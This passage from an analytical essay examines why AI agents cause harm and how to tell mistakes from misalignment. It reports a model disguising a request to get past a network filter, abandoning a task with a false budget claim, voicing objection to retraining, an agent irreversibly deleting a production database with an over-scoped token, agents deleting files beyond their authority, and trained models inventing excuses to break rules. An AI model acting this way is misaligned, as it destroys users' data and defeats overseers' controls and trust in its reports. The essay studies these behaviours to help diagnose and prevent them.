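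Anthropic used the method on Mythos 5 transcripts that other tools had flagged as concerning. In one, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch some data. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then disguised its next request so the filter wouldn't recognise it. The autoencoder's description of the activations at that point referred to a deliberate workaround for the filter.

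In another transcript, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively for a survey and to take its time. The model made one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The descriptions of its activations mentioned "token budget exhaustion", which means running out of the amount of text the model can process, although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining.

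The model ignored its instructions both times, but the readings suggest different causes. In the first case, it seems to have known it was getting round a restriction. In the second, it may have stopped because of a false belief about how much budget it had left, though from the transcript alone it looks lazy. If it did have that false belief, telling it the correct amount might have fixed the problem, although it had apparently ignored the counter.

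Anthropic warns that these autoencoders can hallucinate, and says their descriptions alone show only that a model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. For example, in a conversation about its autonomy and its objections to retraining, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent and said it would not sabotage anything, while the autoencoder described it as weighing sabotage. The idea of sabotage could have come from the topic of the conversation.

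The same problem affects the token-budget reading. The counter was part of the model's input, so the activations might well have represented a budget even if this had no influence on the decision to stop. The reading of the disguised request is more convincing, but mainly because the request itself is strong evidence, since testing whether a network works doesn't require disguising an address. The activations therefore add least in this case. Anthropic's executive summary nonetheless says that its analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive", which is a stronger claim than its warning about the method supports.

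Researchers can strengthen a reading by confirming it with another method, then changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this for a different pattern, the model's awareness that a grader would score its work. Results from probes, which measure how strongly an activation points in a chosen direction, broadly matched those from the autoencoder. When the researchers suppressed the directions associated with grading, a version of Mythos 5 declared less often that it had followed instructions, and its training score fell. This is evidence that those directions affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports no such test for either the disguised request or the abandoned search.

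Different methods don't always agree so well. Anthropic also used autoencoders, probes and direct questions to measure whether Mythos 5 suspected that it was in a test. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but their results correlated only weakly across the test transcripts. Either they measure different kinds of suspicion, or some are unreliable.

Even a perfectly accurate reading of the disguised request would not identify the cause, because it would show only that the model knew about the restriction, not how likely or serious it thought the harm was. Separating the three errors would require a reading of those estimates, preferably by a method that researchers had tested by altering the estimates and observing the decision change.

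### Asking a judge why the agent acted

Developers have too many transcripts for people to read, so they often use another model as a judge. A judge that looks only for harmful actions will flag both honest mistakes and deliberate choices. To separate them, developers have to instruct the judge to check what the agent wrote about the danger before acting. For the agent that deletes a storage volume, the instructions might include invented examples like these.

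| What the agent wrote before deleting | Error it suggests | What the judge should check |
|---|---|---|
| "This is only a test copy" | Probability error | Whether the agent had already seen that the data was live |
| "There will be a backup" | Stakes error | Whether it had any evidence of one |
| "The rule doesn't cover this" | A misunderstanding, or an excuse | Whether it reads the rule the same way when nothing depends on it |
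| "They could lose everything, but I have to finish" | Weight error | Whether it thought the situation was real |
| Nothing about the danger | None in particular | Whether a reminder changes its decision |

The row about the rule is the hardest to judge. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows this in an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The researchers first trained copies of the model to follow a constitution that included instructions to avoid harm, be honest and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had no such preference for cheeses, so the researchers could use it to check that the training had worked. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the trained copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

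After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the copies that had learned the constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same, but the reasoning differed. A judge checked the reasoning before each model's harmful answers for arguments that the model's rules did not apply. It found them in 92% of cases for the copies with the constitution and 34% for the original model. One of the copies reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model often gave no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

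The copies had answered few requests like the one about the shiv before the researchers began rewarding them for it. So although the argument about the shiv, taken literally, is a misunderstanding of the rule, the models seem to have learned to reach a rewarded conclusion and to find an argument for it. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A judge that accepted such arguments as honest mistakes would misclassify a large share of these answers.

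A reminder should help a model that has forgotten or misread its rules. Khursheed and colleagues put the constitution in the models' instructions and, in a separate test, started the models' reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. This makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation, although a model could still misread a rule it had just seen.

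The experiment used one small model and deliberately rewarded it for breaking its rules, so it can't show how common such excuses are in deployed agents, but it does give a reason to be careful with judges. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of cheating by models trained on a constitution than of cheating by the original model.

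## Cases that blur the division, and what counts as misalignment

Some agents delete data without checking what it is, and their transcripts contain no estimate of the danger. An agent that cares a great deal about avoiding harm may also skip the check if it is confident enough that the deletion is safe. Whether checking seems worth the effort depends on the agent's own estimates of the odds and the stakes, so a skipped check doesn't show that the agent didn't care.

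### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent is about to delete the volume but could first run a query that shows what is on it. If the volume is live, the query reveals this with probability d, and the agent stops. By stopping, it gives up the benefit b but avoids a loss that it counts as w × L̂. To an agent that would otherwise delete the volume, the check is therefore worth

d × p̂ × (w × L̂ − b)

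| Agent | Chance that the volume is live | Loss of live data, as the agent counts it | Value of a check with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability error | 0.1% | $50,000 | $44.91 |
| Stakes error | 2% | $2,500 | $43.20 |
| Weight error | 2% | $2,500 | $43.20 |

With the correct figures, the check would be worth $898. All three agents undervalue it by a factor of about twenty, but all three should still run it if it costs $5. (A clean result wouldn't quite justify the deletion. It would leave a 0.2% chance of live data and an expected loss of $102, so the company would still want the agent to ask.)

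An agent that skips the $5 check must therefore be making a much larger error than any in the table. It would have to put the chance of live data below about 1 in 9,000, expect a loss of less than $378, or give the company's loss a weight below 0.008. Alternatively, it might think the check would almost never work. Or it may not have considered checking at all, in which case none of these figures applies.

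If a check takes almost no effort, an agent that weighs whether to run it will skip it only if it is practically certain of the result or would delete the volume whatever the result was. A tester can test for the second possibility by telling the agent that the volume is live and what harm losing it would do. If the agent then stops, the check could have changed its decision.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

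The fullest account of the PocketOS deletion comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent decided to delete the volume to fix the credential mismatch, and looked for an access token. It found one that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command with the volume's ID, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping car rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

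Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command but not about the backups or the tokens. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the volume and that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, that Railway keeps separate copies off-site, and that narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. So an agent that assumed there was a backup somewhere would have been right, but only by luck if it had no evidence of one.

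The agent could have looked up which environment used the volume, or read about the command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and quotes a warning about this from the documentation. The employee adds that customers have 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through Railway's website. An agent that knew about the 48 hours, but not that the command is an exception, could have thought the deletion was reversible, which would be a factual stakes error.

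Either check would have taken seconds. If one cost ten cents and the other figures from the example stayed the same, an agent with only a probability error would skip it only if it put the chance of live data below about 1 in 450,000. Such confidence would be hard to justify. The agent also wasn't short of time or energy, because it had just searched for a token to delete the volume, and it put more work into that than into finding out what the volume was. Most likely, it never considered whether the volume might be live, though it may also have assumed that the deletion was reversible.

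The agent's own explanation fits this. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. But it wrote this after the damage, largely in the terms of the rules it had broken. One of those rules, as the agent quoted it, prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change a code repository's history. An agent could have read that rule as not covering storage volumes, although its purpose plainly extends to them. Crane published none of the agent's reasoning from before the command, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Abdelwahab thinks agents often misunderstand how production differs from staging, but is describing agents in general.

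Similar failures occur in tests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but another looked old and held the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed only that passage. An agent that didn't care what the user wanted would have had little reason to respect the passage. These agents may have misjudged what the user had authorised, or they may give weight to a user's wishes only when the user states them.

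The software around the model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent product. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, a check the model might otherwise have skipped. Qu and colleagues included only scenarios that could distinguish cautious from overeager behaviour, so their figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

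### Beliefs bent by what the agent wants

An agent may skip a check because it would rather not know the result. Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea and suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts, and the ship sinks. Clifford accepts that the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but finds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017).

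When the ship sailed, the owner was making a probability error, so he might have given the passengers' lives full weight and still let them board. But he made that error because he didn't want to pay for the overhaul.

Training could produce such a belief even if the agent never suppressed a doubt. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI share trader that training rewards for making money and penalises when it is caught trading on inside information. A trader that knows it is committing fraud may be more likely to give itself away, so training could favour one that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. There is some experimental support for this concern. After reinforcement learning, the models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found arguments for breaking their rules, as those in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment did. They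 also played down the harm. It is unclear whether they believed what they wrote.

A conclusion that matches an agent's earlier beliefs is not necessarily the product of motivated reasoning. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents analysing identical data reached different conclusions, strongly in line with their earlier beliefs, although GPT-5.6 Sol was much more consistent than the others. Under Bayes' rule, agents with different starting beliefs should disagree unless the data are decisive. A motivated belief, by contrast, changes when the *benefit* of holding it changes, even if the evidence stays the same. For example, an agent might put the chance that a volume holds live data at 2% when nothing depends on the answer, but at 0.1% when its task depends on deleting the volume.

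An own-stake test would misdiagnose such an agent. If the agent lowers its estimate of the probability of loss only when the company would bear the loss, it will require a benefit of just 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 to risk the company's $50,000. To risk an equal loss to its own objective, it will require 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. The ratio is 0.05, the same as for an agent that has accurate beliefs but gives the company's losses a weight of 0.05. The test assumes that any errors in the estimates are the same in both cases, which is not true here. The tester could discover this by asking the agent for the estimates separately, provided it reports what it believes.

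Telling the agent the true figure may not help for long, because even if it accepts that 2% of such volumes are live, it can still find a reason why this one is different.

### Attitudes to risk

The decision rule assumes that an agent weighs each outcome by its probability. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that beliefs and values alone don't settle what an agent will choose. In their example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner, and both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. The fashionable one takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. If the better meal is worth 10 and the other 4, Kate has given up an expected value of 5 for a certain 4. She does so because she cares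 more than Nate about avoiding the worst result, not because she is wrong about the odds or the food.

An agent could have the opposite attitude and give too little attention to the worst result. Suppose it knows that deleting the volume has a 98% chance of gaining $100 and a 2% chance of a net loss of $49,900, and it gives the company's losses full weight. But when it chooses, it treats the 98% chance of success as though it were 99.9%. The deletion then seems to be worth

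0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $49,900 = $50

so it deletes the volume. This is the same answer that the agent with the probability error reaches, but this agent will say "2%" if anyone asks, and reminding it of the figure changes nothing. It would take the same gamble with its own objective, so an own-stake test would give it a weight of 1. It is reckless without having any of the three errors.

Whether an agent's attitude to risk is a fault depends partly on what its principal wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between an agent that acts as its user's representative, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, and one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude developers should set to get good results. Most people are cautious. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.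 An agent that strictly maximises expected value would therefore take some gambles that most users would refuse. If the chance that the volume held live data were 0.15%, the expected loss would be $75 and the agent would delete it, but a cautious company might prefer to give up an hour to be safe.

We could redescribe a mismatch like this as one of the original errors by counting the company's dislike of gambling as part of the harm. An agent that doesn't know about the dislike would then make an evaluative stakes error, and one that knows and ignores it would make a weight error. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that a theory can treat attitudes to risk as values in this way, but they keep the two apart to assess each separately. Keeping them apart also helps an investigator see what to repair. The agent that treats 98% as 99.9% doesn't need better information about the company's data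 or more concern for it.

Copying the user isn't always right either. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that nobody should build a self-driving car that imitates an owner who speeds and cuts across lanes.

### Agents that act from habit

An agent may also have no stable estimates or priorities. It might delete a volume after an error because deletion often followed errors in the text and practice runs it learned from, then ask first another time because the prompt was worded slightly differently. An investigator could fit values of p̂, L̂ and w to one of these choices, but those values wouldn't predict the next one.

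Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is inconsistent in this sense. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should always ask before deleting, and we score asking as 0 and deleting as 1. If it deletes in 30% of runs, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21) = 70%. If it deletes every time, the error-incoherence is zero.

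The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because hard tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

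For reckless agents, this evidence is weaker than it appears. In the yes-or-no example, the incoherence is always 100% minus the failure rate, so an agent that deletes in only 2% of runs scores 98%. Rare failures count as incoherent whatever caused them, and destructive actions by current agents are rare. An agent with a weight error would also be inconsistent if it counted the loss at close to $100 and small changes in its reasoning changed its decision. Conversely, an agent that firmly believes all staging volumes are disposable would fail the same way every time, and its error would be pure bias without any wrong goal. The measure distinguishes stable causes from unstable ones, but false beliefs and bad priorities can each be stable or unstable.

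Hägele and colleagues think their tasks rewarded roughly what the designers intended, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable. An agent that has learned to finish jobs regardless of the consequences would be such a case.

Other studies disagree about whether models have beliefs that guide what they do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that long conversations and reading could change models' stated beliefs without a matching change in behaviour, or change their behaviour without a matching change in stated beliefs. This suggests that what a model says and what it does can come from different sources. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that it is useful to describe highly capable models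 as having beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better the more capable it is. If so, habit is a more plausible explanation for a weak model's reckless actions than for a strong one's. But even a model with beliefs can sometimes act without using them, as may have happened in the PocketOS deletion.

### Three definitions of misalignment

Researchers who agree about what happened inside an agent can still disagree about whether to call it misaligned. Christiano's definition depends on what the agent was trying to do, and Google DeepMind's depends on what the agent knew. A third possibility is to judge agents by the results of their actions.

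| Case | By intent | By knowledge | By expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief due to missing information | Mistake | Mistake | Misaligned |
| False belief that training favoured | Mistake, on the face of it | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Weight error | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Skipped check | Depends on why it didn't look | Depends on what it already had | Misaligned |
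| Reckless attitude to risk | Misaligned if it knows the principal objects | Misaligned if its designers object | Misaligned |
| Habit | No clear answer | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The case for judging misalignment by results is that the principal suffers the same loss whatever the agent was thinking. Nobody has to work out the agent's reasons, and a developer can't excuse a dangerous product by saying that it meant well. One definition that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, from Iason Gabriel and colleagues, leans toward this view by calling an assistant aligned when it benefits users at their request and in the way they expect.

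Actual results are a poor test, though, because 98 of every 100 reckless deletions in the original example do no harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. Many people in the client's position would still feel wronged, despite being richer. Judging by *expected* results solves this problem, which is why the last column has an answer in every row. But it makes "misaligned" mean nearly the same as "reckless". An agent that nobody told about a live database would belong in the same category as one that knew and didn't care, although a single sentence mentioning the database would fix only the first.

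Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment is based on knowledge, in a broader sense than usual. Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misaligned if it has "intrinsic" causes that the designers wouldn't endorse, meaning causes present in the model or its training. A cause counts as intrinsic if researchers could train a probe to detect it in the model's activations, even if the model couldn't put it into words. "Extrinsic" causes lie in the outside world, as when an assistant makes a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Harm of this kind is a mistake, and the main remedy is to give the system more information or make it more capable.

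This definition handles the share trader well, since its honest belief came from rewards for undetected fraud. It also covers habits, because Shah and colleagues explicitly include "instinctive" biases. But its limits are unclear, because overconfidence is also a property of the model, and probably of its training, so many probability errors could count as misalignment. A skipped check has causes both inside and outside the model. At PocketOS, the model tended to delete without looking, and the volume was live. It isn't clear from the definition which of these made the deletion harmful.

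The **intent** definition makes the distinction that matters most for repairing an agent. If an agent is trying to do what its principal wants, information, skill and corrections all make it safer, and it has reason to welcome them. An agent with a weight error can use the same improvements to pursue its own priorities more effectively. This is a good reason not to count honest errors as misalignment, even when they cause more damage than a deliberate act.

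The definition is hardest to apply to agents that don't clearly try to do anything. An agent acting from habit is trying neither to harm its principal nor to do what its principal wants, so it seems wrong to call it aligned. It can also be unclear whether an agent that skips a check is aligned, since trying to protect someone's data normally includes a quick look at what one is about to delete.

Motivated beliefs blur the division only if we judge intent at the moment of the act. The shipowner believed his passengers were safe when the ship left port, but he wasn't trying to keep them safe when he decided not to have it inspected. Similarly, an agent may sincerely believe each of its estimates of the danger, but if those estimates fall whenever its task requires a deletion, the process that produces them favors the task over the principal's interests.
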